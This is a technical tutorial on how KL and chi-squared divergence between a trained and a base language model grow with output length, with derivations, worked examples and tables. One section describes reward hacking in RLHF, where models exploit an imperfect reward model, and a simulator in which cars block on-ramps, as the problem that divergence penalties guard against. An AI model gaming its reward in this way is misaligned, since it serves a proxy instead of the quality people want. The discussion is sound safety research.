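# How chi-squared divergence between language models multiplies with output length

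## Two models, one output, and two ways to measure the difference

Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates text by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train a model in several stages, and each stage shifts the probabilities. A divergence measures the size of that shift as a single number. It is zero when two models give the same probability to every text, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

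Language-model researchers usually measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, though some would like to replace it with chi-squared divergence. On a single token, the two measures usually lead to much the same conclusion. On a long output, they differ because KL adds up from token to token while chi-squared compounds, roughly as interest does. Anyone computing, estimating or penalising chi-squared divergence between two language models has to deal with that compounding.

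Throughout, P is the trained model, whose outputs someone is optimising or judging. Q is the base model, the reference from which P has departed.

### The probability of a whole output

Call the prompt plus the tokens written so far the prefix. At each step a model turns the prefix into a distribution over the next token, so the probability of a whole output y, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, in reply to a prompt x is a product:

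$$P(y) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require tokens to be independent. The last token is a special one that marks the end of the output, which lets the model's probabilities sum to one over outputs of different lengths. Papers on reinforcement learning often use other terms for the same objects. For example, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls the prefix a state, the next token an action and the finished output a trajectory.

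For a given output, the token ratio $w_t$ is P's probability of the token at position t divided by Q's, with the same prefix for both. The sequence ratio W is P's probability of the whole output divided by Q's. Each model's probability of the output is the product of its token probabilities, so W is the product of the token ratios. $W_t$ denotes the product up to token t.

Suppose an output has three tokens, to which Q gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 and P gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The token ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 1. Their product is 1.8, so P is 1.8 times as likely as Q to write exactly this output (0.144 against 0.08). Software works with logarithms to avoid multiplying many small numbers. The sample code for Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sums the log-probabilities of the tokens under each model and subtracts one sum from the other, which gives log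 W for that output.

### KL and chi-squared as averages of W

W varies from one output to the next. If P writes the outputs, W tends to be above 1, because P favours the outputs that it likes better than Q does. If Q writes them, W averages exactly 1. Both divergences are averages of some function of W. With $\mathbb{E}_P$ for an average over outputs drawn from P, $\mathbb{E}_Q$ for one over outputs drawn from Q, and natural logarithms:

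$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \;=\; \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[\log W]$$

$$\chi^2(P\|Q) \;=\; \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)} - 1 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q[W^2] - 1 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[W] - 1$$

The two averages in the second line are equal because $P^2/Q = QW^2 = PW$. Since W averages 1 under Q, subtracting 1 from the average of W² under Q gives the variance of W. So chi-squared divergence is the variance of the sequence ratio when the base model generates the sequence, $\mathbb{E}_Q[(W-1)^2]$.

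The sums run over every possible output, so nobody evaluates them directly for real models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ outputs of ten tokens. The same formulas apply to a single step if we replace P and Q with the two models' next-token distributions at a given prefix. The result is called the per-token divergence, and its sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary has tokens.

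Neither measure is symmetric, so exchanging P and Q generally changes its value. Both are infinite if P can produce an output that has probability zero under Q. KL divergence is never larger than chi-squared divergence, because log W is at most W − 1 for every positive W, and averaging both sides under P gives KL ≤ χ². KL places no upper limit on chi-squared, so two models can have a tiny KL divergence and an enormous chi-squared divergence.

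Papers define chi-squared divergence differently, so their numbers are not always directly comparable. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which studies ways of picking the best of several sampled answers, defines it as above. Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front, so the average of W under P is 1 + 2D, where D is their divergence. When they use chi-squared as a training penalty, they drop both the constant and the factor and use the same symbol for the average of W itself. This does not affect optimisation, where only the penalty's slope and its tunable weight matter, but copying a value from one formula into the other introduces an error too large to dismiss as rounding.

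### One token with two options

Let the output be a single token with two options. Q gives each option 0.5. P gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.55\,\log 1.1 + 0.45\,\log 0.9 = 0.05242 - 0.04741 = 0.00501$$

$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.55^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.45^2}{0.5} - 1 = 0.605 + 0.405 - 1 = 0.01$$

(With the extra ½, chi-squared would be 0.005. The plain average of W under P is 1.01.)

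Chi-squared is almost exactly twice KL here because every ratio W is close to 1. Let W = 1 + u. When u is small, W log W is close to u + u²/2. The average of W log W under Q is the KL divergence, and u averages zero under Q, so KL is close to half the average of u², which is half of chi-squared. As long as every ratio stays near 1, the two measures differ by little more than a constant factor.

KL and chi-squared no longer agree when P gives an option many times the probability that Q does. Suppose Q gives the first option a probability of 0.001 and the second 0.999, while P gives them 0.1 and 0.9. P then picks the first option a hundred times as often as Q does. KL is 0.37 and chi-squared is 9.81, about 27 times as large. Nearly all of the chi-squared value comes from the first option, which Q almost never picks.

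### Why training penalises departure from the base model

Developers use these numbers when they train a model to give better answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is reliable mainly on answers like those it was fitted to, which typically came from the base model. Huang and colleagues describe how the language model drifts towards answers that the human-labelled data don't cover, where the reward model is inaccurate, and its measured score keeps rising while the true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. According to *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a model with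 billions of parameters finds such shortcuts to a high score very quickly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning that reaches wildly wrong answers.

This problem predates language models and also occurs outside them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) discusses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, but the designer rewards average speed instead. When humans drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars, trained to maximise average speed, learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely and the cars on the ramps never got anywhere. The correlation between speed and shorter commutes held for the behaviour the designer had in mind but failed outside it.

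The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model. The standard objective, as given in *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of P from Q, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In an RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained models with a small reward model and scored them with a larger, more robust one, which they treated as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37. Over five runs, the median score was 9.16 after training without a penalty and 16.81 after training with a well-chosen KL penalty.

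A developer cannot simply set β very high, because the model can't improve without some divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, for the best possible model under the KL objective, the gain in average reward equals the penalty's weight times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions.

According to Lambert, KL to a reference model was still the most popular penalty in RLHF as of 2026. It is less standard outside RLHF. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem, the reward is much harder to game. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists recent training recipes for reasoning and tool use that omit the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The case for any such penalty is strongest when the reward is a fitted model that is valid only within a limited range.

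### The case for chi-squared

Some researchers think KL penalizes large ratios too weakly. In an average over P's outputs, one that P writes a thousand times as often as Q counts as log 1000, about 6.9, for KL and as 1000 for chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the KL penalty as linear in log W and the chi-squared penalty as exponential in it. The choice of penalty affects how far training can move a model. Huang and colleagues show that, for a reward with range R, the optimal model under a KL penalty can have sequence ratios of up to about exp(R/β), whereas adding a chi-squared term caps them at about 1 + R/β. For R/β = 10, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

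There is a second argument, and it concerns what the number guarantees. Let g be any quantity that depends on the output: its length, say, or the error that the reward model makes on it. Its average under P differs from its average under Q, and chi-squared limits by how much. The derivation takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(W-1)\,(g - \mathbb{E}_Q[g])\big]$$

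$$\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[(W-1)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[(g-\mathbb{E}_Q[g])^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{sd}_Q(g)$$

The first line holds because the average of g under P equals the average of W times g under Q, and subtracting the constant $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$ from g changes nothing, since W − 1 averages zero under Q. The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The average of g therefore increases by at most the standard deviation of g under the base model times the square root of chi-squared. Applying the same steps to −g gives the same bound on a decrease.

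The one-token example reaches this limit exactly. If g is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, its average moves from 0.5 to 0.55, a change of 0.05. Its standard deviation under Q is 0.5 and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

When g is the reward model's error, the inequality helps bound reward hacking by limiting how much the average error can differ between the base model and the trained model. For example, if the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the base model's outputs and chi-squared is 4, the two averages differ by at most 0.4. Laidlaw and colleagues base their guarantee against reward hacking on this inequality, and Huang and colleagues use a similar one to show how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from Q to P.

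KL gives no such guarantee in terms of the standard deviation. Suppose Q writes a certain kind of output with probability 10⁻¹² and P writes it with probability 0.001, and both models give all other outputs the same relative probabilities. Let g be a million on outputs of that kind and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation under Q is about 1. Moving from Q to P raises the average of g by about 1000, or a thousand standard deviations. KL is only about 0.02, which would look harmless. Chi-squared is about a million, and its square root, about 1000, matches the shift in standard deviations.

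Reward errors of a million are arguably unrealistic, and KL does give a guarantee when g has a limited range. By Pinsker's inequality, the average moves by at most the width of that range times √(KL/2). Which divergence is more useful therefore depends on what is known about the error. The chi-squared bound uses the typical size of the error on base outputs, while the KL bound uses the largest error possible on any output. For a reward model fitted to base outputs, the typical error is more likely to be small. It is still hard to measure, because a sample of ordinary size from Q would contain none of the one-in-a-trillion outputs, and the estimated standard deviation in this example would be zero.

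The experiments support the chi-squared penalty less strongly than the theory does. In the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty reached a median of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the spread of the KL runs across random seeds (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied much less (0.07).

All of this holds for whole outputs as well as single tokens, because the definitions and the inequality depend only on W. For a real answer, W is a product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios. If P and Q differ at every token as slightly as 0.55 differs from 0.5, KL is 0.005 and chi-squared is 0.01 after the first token. The next question is how large each becomes after a thousand tokens.

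## Computing the divergence of a whole output from its tokens

If no token depended on the ones before it, a thousand tokens with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 would give a KL of about 5 and a chi-squared of about 21,000. But a language model's tokens depend on what came before, and so do the differences between two models. P and Q may be nearly identical after one opening sentence and very different after another. KL has a simple exact rule that accounts for this dependence. Chi-squared also has an exact rule, but applying it requires more than the average per-token divergence.

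Let T be the maximum output length in tokens. When an output ends early, we can fill the remaining positions with blanks that both models write with probability 1. The token ratio of a blank is 1, so blanks leave both divergences unchanged.

### KL adds up

W is the product of the token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log W = \log w_1 + \log w_2 + \cdots + \log w_T$$

KL divergence averages this sum over outputs drawn from P, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another. To average a single term, $\log w_t$, hold the prefix fixed at first. Over the tokens that P might write next, $\log w_t$ averages to the per-token KL divergence at that prefix, which we can write as $k_t$. It varies from prefix to prefix, so the last step is to average it over the prefixes that P writes:

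$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P[k_t]$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove it for any pair of joint distributions, so it covers any two models that generate one token at a time from the same vocabulary. The prefixes have to come from P, because averaging $k_t$ over prefixes from Q generally gives a different total.

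The per-token values also have to be divergences at a given prefix. Polyanskiy and Wu show that summing divergences between the models' overall token frequencies at each position can overestimate or underestimate the KL divergence of the whole output. If the second token always repeats the first under both models, it adds nothing to the KL divergence, but the sum counts the first token's divergence twice. If the models have the same token frequencies at every position but combine the tokens differently, the sum is zero although the KL divergence is positive.

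The sum can also be seen as a path from Q to P, which Polyanskiy and Wu set as an exercise. Each point on the path is a hybrid distribution, with the first t tokens sampled from P and the rest from Q, so the hybrid is Q at t = 0 and P at t = T. Going from t − 1 to t changes only how token t is sampled, and the KL divergence between these two hybrids is exactly $\mathbb{E}_P[k_t]$. The KL divergence between P and Q is therefore the sum of the KL divergences over the T steps.

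### Independent tokens multiply

Chi-squared depends on the average of W², which is a product of squared token ratios. If these ratios are independent, the average of the product equals the product of their averages. Without independence, this generally fails, although the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

Suppose for now that every output has T tokens and that neither model's distribution for token t depends on the prefix. Write $c_t$ for the per-token chi-squared divergence. By definition, $w_t^2$ averages $1 + c_t$ under Q. Since the token ratios are independent of one another, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

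$$1 + \chi^2(P\|Q) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q[w_1^2\, w_2^2 \cdots w_T^2] \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + c_t)$$

If two tokens each have a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the divergence of the pair is 1.01² − 1 = 0.0201. This is the sum of the two divergences, 0.02, plus their product, 0.0001. The extra 0.0001 hardly matters for two tokens, but terms like it make the divergence compound as the output gets longer.

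Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum:

$$\log\big(1 + \chi^2(P\|Q)\big) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 + c_t)$$

The left-hand side is the order-2 Rényi divergence. Rényi divergences are a family with one parameter, the order, and KL is the divergence of order 1 (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). The value never falls as the order rises, so KL is at most log(1 + χ²), which is a tighter bound than χ² itself.

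### The exact rule for chi-squared

In a real model, $c_t$ changes with the prefix, and the ratio at one position is no longer independent of the ratios before it. An exact rule still exists. To derive it, separate the last token from the rest and hold the prefix fixed. $W_{T-1}$ is then a fixed number, and $w_T^2$ averages $1 + c_T$ over the tokens that Q might write next. Averaging over the prefixes from Q gives

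$$\mathbb{E}_Q[W_T^2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[W_{T-1}^2\,(1 + c_T)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Q[W_{T-1}^2] + \mathbb{E}_Q[W_{T-1}^2\, c_T]$$

Subtracting 1 from both sides shows that the last token raises the chi-squared divergence by $\mathbb{E}_Q[W_{T-1}^2\, c_T]$. The same step applies to the token before it, and so on back to the first, where there is no earlier ratio and $W_0 = 1$. The result is

$$\chi^2(P\|Q) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[W_{t-1}^2\, c_t\big] \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\big[W_{t-1}\, c_t\big]$$

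The right-hand form is the easiest to compare with KL. Both divergences sum over positions and average a per-token divergence over prefixes sampled from P, but chi-squared also weights each prefix by $W_{t-1}$. A disagreement between the models therefore counts for more after a prefix that is more likely under P than under the other model, and for less after one that is less likely under P.

Because of this factor, adding up the divergences between neighbouring hybrids on the path from Q to P usually gives the wrong total for chi-squared, although it gives the correct total for KL. The chi-squared divergence between neighbouring hybrids is $\mathbb{E}_P[c_t]$, without the factor, because both hybrids draw the tokens before token t from the same model.

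The power of W is 2 if the prefixes come from Q and 1 if they come from P. The online course notes *f-Divergence* state the rule correctly for prefixes from Q, but the proof below it ends with an average over P and the fourth power of the ratio. Code that uses that last line will overstate the contribution of prefixes that are more likely under P than under Q.

### The tilted distribution

The sum can also become a product, much like the one for independent tokens. The trick is to treat the weights as part of the distribution. Under Q, the squared prefix ratio $W_{t-1}^2$ averages $1 + \chi^2_{t-1}$, where $\chi^2_{t-1}$ is the divergence of the first t − 1 tokens. Dividing by that average gives weights that average 1, and multiplying Q by them gives a new distribution over prefixes:

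$$R_{t-1} \;=\; \frac{Q\,W_{t-1}^2}{1 + \chi^2_{t-1}} \;=\; \frac{P^2/Q}{1 + \chi^2_{t-1}}$$

(P and Q here stand for the two models' probabilities of the prefix.) This is the tilted distribution. It leans beyond P, in the direction away from Q. With it, each token multiplies 1 + χ² by a single factor:

$$1 + \chi^2(P\|Q) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{R_{t-1}}[c_t]\big)$$

Polyanskiy and Wu give the general version for Rényi divergences of any order, in which the logarithms of such factors add. At order λ, the tilted distribution is proportional to $P^{\lambda} Q^{1-\lambda}$. When λ = 1, this is P, which is why the KL rule draws its prefixes from P.

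The tilted distribution can differ a great deal from both models. In the previous section's example, Q gives a token a probability of 0.001 and P gives it 0.1. The ratio is 100, and the tilted distribution gives the token a probability of about 0.92. Suppose the models' next-token probabilities differ only after this token, with a per-token chi-squared divergence of 1. This difference adds 0.1 to the sum of P-averaged per-token divergences, because P produces the first token one time in ten, but it adds 10 to the chi-squared divergence of the output. The P-averaged sum is therefore 9.91, while the output's divergence is 19.81.

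The formula takes the logarithm after averaging 1 + $c_t$ over tilted prefixes. Averaging log(1 + $c_t$) instead and adding up the results gives too small a total whenever $c_t$ varies. The formula also requires a separate tilted distribution for each prefix length. Prefixes cut from tilted whole outputs over-represent those that lead to large disagreements later, because the tilt of a whole output includes ratios from tokens that come after the prefix.

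The product form also shows that the simple rule for independent tokens works for a real model when $c_t$ has the same value at every prefix of a given length. The average of $c_t$ is then that value under any distribution, so the tilt makes no difference. This holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

### A two-token example

Two tokens are enough to show why average per-token values can't determine the chi-squared divergence of an output. Let the first token be A or B. Q gives each a probability of 0.5, and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the first token's chi-squared divergence is

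$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.5} - 1 = 1.62 + 0.02 - 1 = 0.64$$

In one case, the models differ on the second token only after A, where the per-token chi-squared divergence is 0.1. In another, they differ only after B, where it is 0.9. P writes A nine times as often as B, so the average over P is 0.09 in both cases, and the per-token sum is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73.

The exact rule gives different answers. If the models differ after A, the second token adds 0.5 × 1.8² × 0.1 = 0.162, and the total is 0.802. If they differ after B, it adds 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.9 = 0.018, and the total is 0.658. The product form gives the same totals. The tilted distribution gives A a probability of 1.62/1.64, or about 0.988, so the totals are 1.64 × (1 + 0.988 × 0.1) − 1 and 1.64 × (1 + 0.012 × 0.9) − 1.

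| | Models differ after A | Models differ after B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-token chi-squared after A | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second-token chi-squared after B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Per-token sum, prefixes from P | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Per-token sum, prefixes from Q | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Product of (1 + P-average), minus 1 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| **Chi-squared of the output** | **0.802** | **0.658** |
| KL of the output | 0.414 | 0.425 |

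(For the KL row, Q splits the second token evenly between two options. P gives the likelier option about 0.66 in the first column and about 0.97 in the second.)

Drawing the prefixes from Q is worse in this example because it ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Multiplying the P-averages instead of adding them still gives both cases the same value, 0.788. This product is wrong because it omits a covariance. The average of $W_{t-1}\,c_t$ under P equals the product of their separate averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the models disagree most after prefixes that are more likely under P than under Q, and negative when they disagree most after prefixes that are less likely under P. The covariances in the two cases are 0.0144 and −0.1296, exactly the amounts by which the true values differ from 0.788.

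KL and chi-squared also rank the two cases differently. KL is slightly larger when the models differ after B, where the disagreement is severe but rare under P. Chi-squared gives that disagreement very little weight because P is less likely than Q to write B. Two people who compare the same models with different divergences can therefore disagree about which one has moved further from its base model, even if neither has made a mistake.

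### What per-token limits guarantee

Per-token values still limit the chi-squared divergence of the output. In the product form, each factor is 1 plus an average of $c_t$, and an average can't exceed the largest value or fall below the smallest. So if $c_t$ is at most c at every prefix and every position,

$$1 + \chi^2(P\|Q) \;\le\; (1 + c)^T$$

Polyanskiy and Wu give a slightly sharper form of this upper bound as an exercise, with a separate maximum for each position. The same argument gives a lower bound. If $c_t$ is at least c everywhere, then 1 + χ² is at least $(1 + c)^T$. This lower bound requires every output to have T tokens, because the blanks after an early ending have zero divergence. If outputs vary in length, the exponent has to be the length of the shortest.

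How close the upper limit is to the true divergence depends on where the largest values lie, because the limit is calculated as though the models always reached the worst prefix. In the two-token example, the limit is 1.64 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.804 when the models differ after A, very close to the true 0.802. When they differ after B, it is 1.64 × 1.9 − 1 = 2.116, more than three times the true 0.658.

A maximum over all prefixes is also hard to establish for a language model, because a prefix missing from a sample may have a much larger $c_t$ than any prefix in it. Any bound on the maximum has to hold by construction. For example, if a decoding rule keeps every token ratio $w_t$ below some number r, then $c_t$ is at most r − 1, because $1 + c_t$ is the average of $w_t$ under P.

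### Which other divergences have a rule

Chi-squared compounds across tokens because of its product rule. *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (Cruz, Calmon and Yu, preprint, August 2026) shows that there are few candidates for a divergence that is as sensitive to large ratios but grows more slowly with output length.

Their theorem concerns f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(W) under Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (Outcomes that have probability zero under Q need a separate term.) Chi-squared uses $f(x) = (x-1)^2$ and KL uses $f(x) = x\log x$. An f-divergence tensorizes, in their definition, if the divergence of two independent parts depends only on the divergences of the parts. That is, some function τ satisfies

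$$D_f(P_1 \otimes P_2 \,\|\, Q_1 \otimes Q_2) \;=\; \tau\big(D_f(P_1\|Q_1),\; D_f(P_2\|Q_2)\big)$$

for every choice of distributions with finite divergences, where ⊗ joins two independent parts. τ receives two numbers and nothing else about the distributions.

Cruz and colleagues prove that the only possible form for τ is

$$\tau(d_1, d_2) \;=\; d_1 + d_2 + \gamma\, d_1 d_2$$

where γ is a constant that belongs to the divergence. The main idea of the proof is short. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two pairs of distributions produces the first part. The coin has the same odds under both models, and its result appears in the output. The divergence of the first part is then the average of the two possible divergences, weighted by the odds, and the divergence of the whole is the corresponding average of the two possible wholes. So with $d_2$ fixed, τ has to be a straight line in $d_1$.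 By symmetry, it is also a straight line in $d_2$ when $d_1$ is fixed. Finally, a part on which the models agree can't change the total, so τ(0, d) = d. Only the formula above satisfies all of this.

Cruz and colleagues then find every f-divergence that obeys such a rule. When γ is zero, the divergence is a combination of forward KL(P‖Q) and reverse KL(Q‖P) with non-negative weights. Otherwise, it is a power divergence, a constant times the average of $W^{\alpha} - 1$ under Q for some power α. Earlier work reached a similar list by assuming that τ was a polynomial, but Cruz and colleagues prove their result without that assumption.

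| Divergence | γ | Rule for two independent parts | Over many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | $d_1 + d_2 + d_1 d_2$ | compounds without limit |
| Half of chi-squared | 2 | $d_1 + d_2 + 2 d_1 d_2$ | compounds without limit |
| KL, forward or reverse | 0 | $d_1 + d_2$ | adds without limit |
| Squared Hellinger | −½ | $d_1 + d_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} d_1 d_2$ | levels off at 2 |
| Total variation | none | none | levels off at 1 |

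The last column assumes that the models differ by the same amount at every token.

When γ is not zero, the rule means that 1 + γD for the whole equals the product of 1 + γD over the parts. For chi-squared, this is the product rule derived above. The size of γ depends on how the divergence is scaled, and halving the divergence doubles γ. Huang and colleagues use a halved chi-squared, so 1 + 2D multiplies in their version. Rescaling doesn't change the sign of γ, which determines whether the divergence compounds (positive) or saturates (negative).

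Squared Hellinger distance is the average of $(1 - \sqrt{W})^2$ under Q, and it saturates because 1 − ½H² shrinks with every token on which the models differ. A thousand independent tokens with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 bring it to about 1.43 out of a possible 2. It doesn't overflow, but on longer outputs it gets so close to 2 that it no longer separates models that differ moderately from those that differ enormously.

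Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. It has no composition rule. If Q gives two options 0.5 each and P gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1 for one token and 0.11 for two independent tokens. If Q instead gives three options 0, 0.9 and 0.1 and P gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the total variation is still 0.1 for one token but 0.19 for two. A composition rule would have to calculate the two-token value from the per-token values alone, and these are 0.1 and 0.1 in both cases, so it could not give both results. Cruz and colleagues rule out a composition rule more generally by looking at small differences between models. Any divergence with such a rule has to shrink with the square of the log-ratio as two models approach each other, whereas total variation shrinks only in proportion to the log-ratio.

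Adding two divergences that each have a rule for combining tokens doesn't always give a third that has one. Huang and colleagues use the sum of KL and chi-squared as a penalty. This sum is a valid f-divergence, but Cruz and colleagues point out that sums of this kind generally don't tensorize. For independent tokens, the combined value for each token isn't enough to compute the divergence of the whole output, so one has to track the KL and chi-squared parts separately and add them at the end.

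All of these rules assume independent parts, so a divergence that has one may still have no simple total for real models, whose tokens depend on one another. Chi-squared has a rule, but the two-token example shows that no formula based on its P-averaged per-token values gives the total. For dependent tokens, the available bounds vary with the divergence. The total variation of an output is at most the sum of the per-token values averaged over prefixes from P, as Polyanskiy and Wu show in an exercise. They also cite a theorem that squared Hellinger distance is at most a fixed constant times the corresponding sum. No constant would work for chi-squared, because the factor $W_{t-1}$ can make a disagreement contribute any multiple of its average under P.

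## How fast the divergence grows, and when it does not

If two models differ by the same amount at every prefix, the product rule is exact, and a single per-token measurement is enough to project the divergence of a whole output. Let k be the per-token KL divergence and c the per-token chi-squared divergence. For an output of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL} = Tk, \qquad \log(1+\chi^2) = T\log(1+c), \qquad \chi^2 = (1+c)^T - 1$$

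The middle form is the safest to compute with, because its values stay small enough for a computer to store.

### A small difference at every token

In the first section's example, Q gives a token's two options probabilities of 0.5 each and P gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so k is 0.00501 and c is 0.01. If every token of an output is like this one, the divergences grow as follows.

| Tokens | KL | log(1 + χ²) | χ² |
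|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0995 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9.95 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99.5 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 37,100 | 186 | 369 | 2 × 10¹⁶⁰ |
| 80,300 | 402 | 799 | 10³⁴⁷ |

The quantity 1 + χ² doubles every 70 tokens from the start. Over the first few dozen tokens, χ² appears to grow linearly because it is still less than 1.

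The last two rows use the output lengths of real models. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave nine frontier models 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. GPT-5.6 Sol Max wrote an average of 37,100 tokens per problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80,300. Easier problems take fewer tokens. In *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests a way of shortening a model's reasoning, one problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition took an average of 3,266 tokens without the shortening, which is still enough to bring chi-squared to about 10¹⁴ in this example. The chi-squared values only show how a fixed difference of 0.01 per token grows over such lengths. They don't measure how far these models are from their own base models.

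Numbers this large also overflow, so code that multiplies ratios instead of adding their logarithms will return infinity. The largest value that a 32-bit floating-point number can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸, which this example passes after 8,900 tokens. It exceeds the 64-bit limit after about 71,300 tokens, which is fewer than Opus 4.6 wrote on an average problem.

### Why the logarithm is about twice KL

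In every row of the table, log(1 + χ²) is almost exactly twice KL. For a small difference, log(1 + c) is about c, and c is about 2k, as the first section showed. Each token therefore adds about 2k to log(1 + χ²), and the sum over all tokens is about 2 × KL. As a rule of thumb, when small differences are spread evenly over an output, chi-squared is about exp(2 × KL) − 1. For a KL of 5, this gives 22,000, close to the true 21,000.

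The factor of two has a more informative explanation. KL is the mean of log W over P's outputs, but log W also varies from output to output, and chi-squared depends on that variation. Averaging W means averaging an exponential, so outputs with an unusually high log W add more than outputs with an unusually low one take away. If log W roughly follows a bell curve with variance v, then

$$\log(1+\chi^2) \;\approx\; \mathrm{KL} + \frac{v}{2}$$

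At 1,000 tokens in the example, KL is 5.01 and v/2 is 4.98, so about half of the exponent comes from the mean of log W and half from its spread. When log W has no spread, log(1 + χ²) equals KL, and it can never be lower than KL.

Anantharam (2017), in *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences*, proves a formula that contains this lower limit. At order 2, it becomes

$$\log\big(1+\chi^2(P\|Q)\big) \;=\; \max_{\mu}\,\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|Q) - 2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|P)\,\big]$$

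where μ ranges over distributions on outputs that P can write. (Anantharam divides by an extra factor of 2 at this order, so values from the paper need doubling.) Setting μ = P gives the lower limit, KL(P‖Q). The tilted distribution attains the maximum. Any other choice of μ gives a valid lower bound, which is useful when the tilted distribution is out of reach.

For example, let μ be P restricted to outputs with some feature, such as a particular phrase. If an output has the feature with probability a under P and b under Q, the formula implies that 1 + χ² is at least a²/b. So if a phrase appears in 10% of P's answers and one in a million of Q's, chi-squared is at least about 10,000, however the two models behave otherwise.

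### Rare tokens

Chi-squared can also become large without a long output. Suppose a token has probability 10⁻⁶ under Q and 0.01 under P, and the models otherwise agree. Then

$$1 + c = \frac{0.01^2}{10^{-6}} + \frac{0.99^2}{0.999999} \approx 101, \qquad k \approx 0.082$$

This one position raises 1 + χ² as much as 464 of the 0.55/0.45 tokens would, but raises KL only as much as 16 of them. Two such positions bring 1 + χ² to about 10,200 and KL to only 0.16. Nearly all of the 10,200 comes from outputs that contain the rare token in both positions, which P generates once in 10,000 samples.

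More generally, a token whose probability goes from b to a under P adds about a²/b to 1 + c. This contribution starts to matter when a is around the square root of b. If b is one in a million, a probability of one in a thousand under P is enough to double 1 + χ².

A rare token has many chances to appear in a long output. Suppose training raises one token's probability under P from one in a million to one in ten thousand at every position. P then uses the token in about one of every ten 1,000-token outputs, which a reader might never notice. KL is only 0.36, but chi-squared is about 17,000, close to its value when the models differ at every token. The rule of thumb fails here because it gives 1.1.

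The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each position in the trained models' answers, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the one trained under stricter constraints. A model fine-tuned to imitate example answers differed at many more positions.

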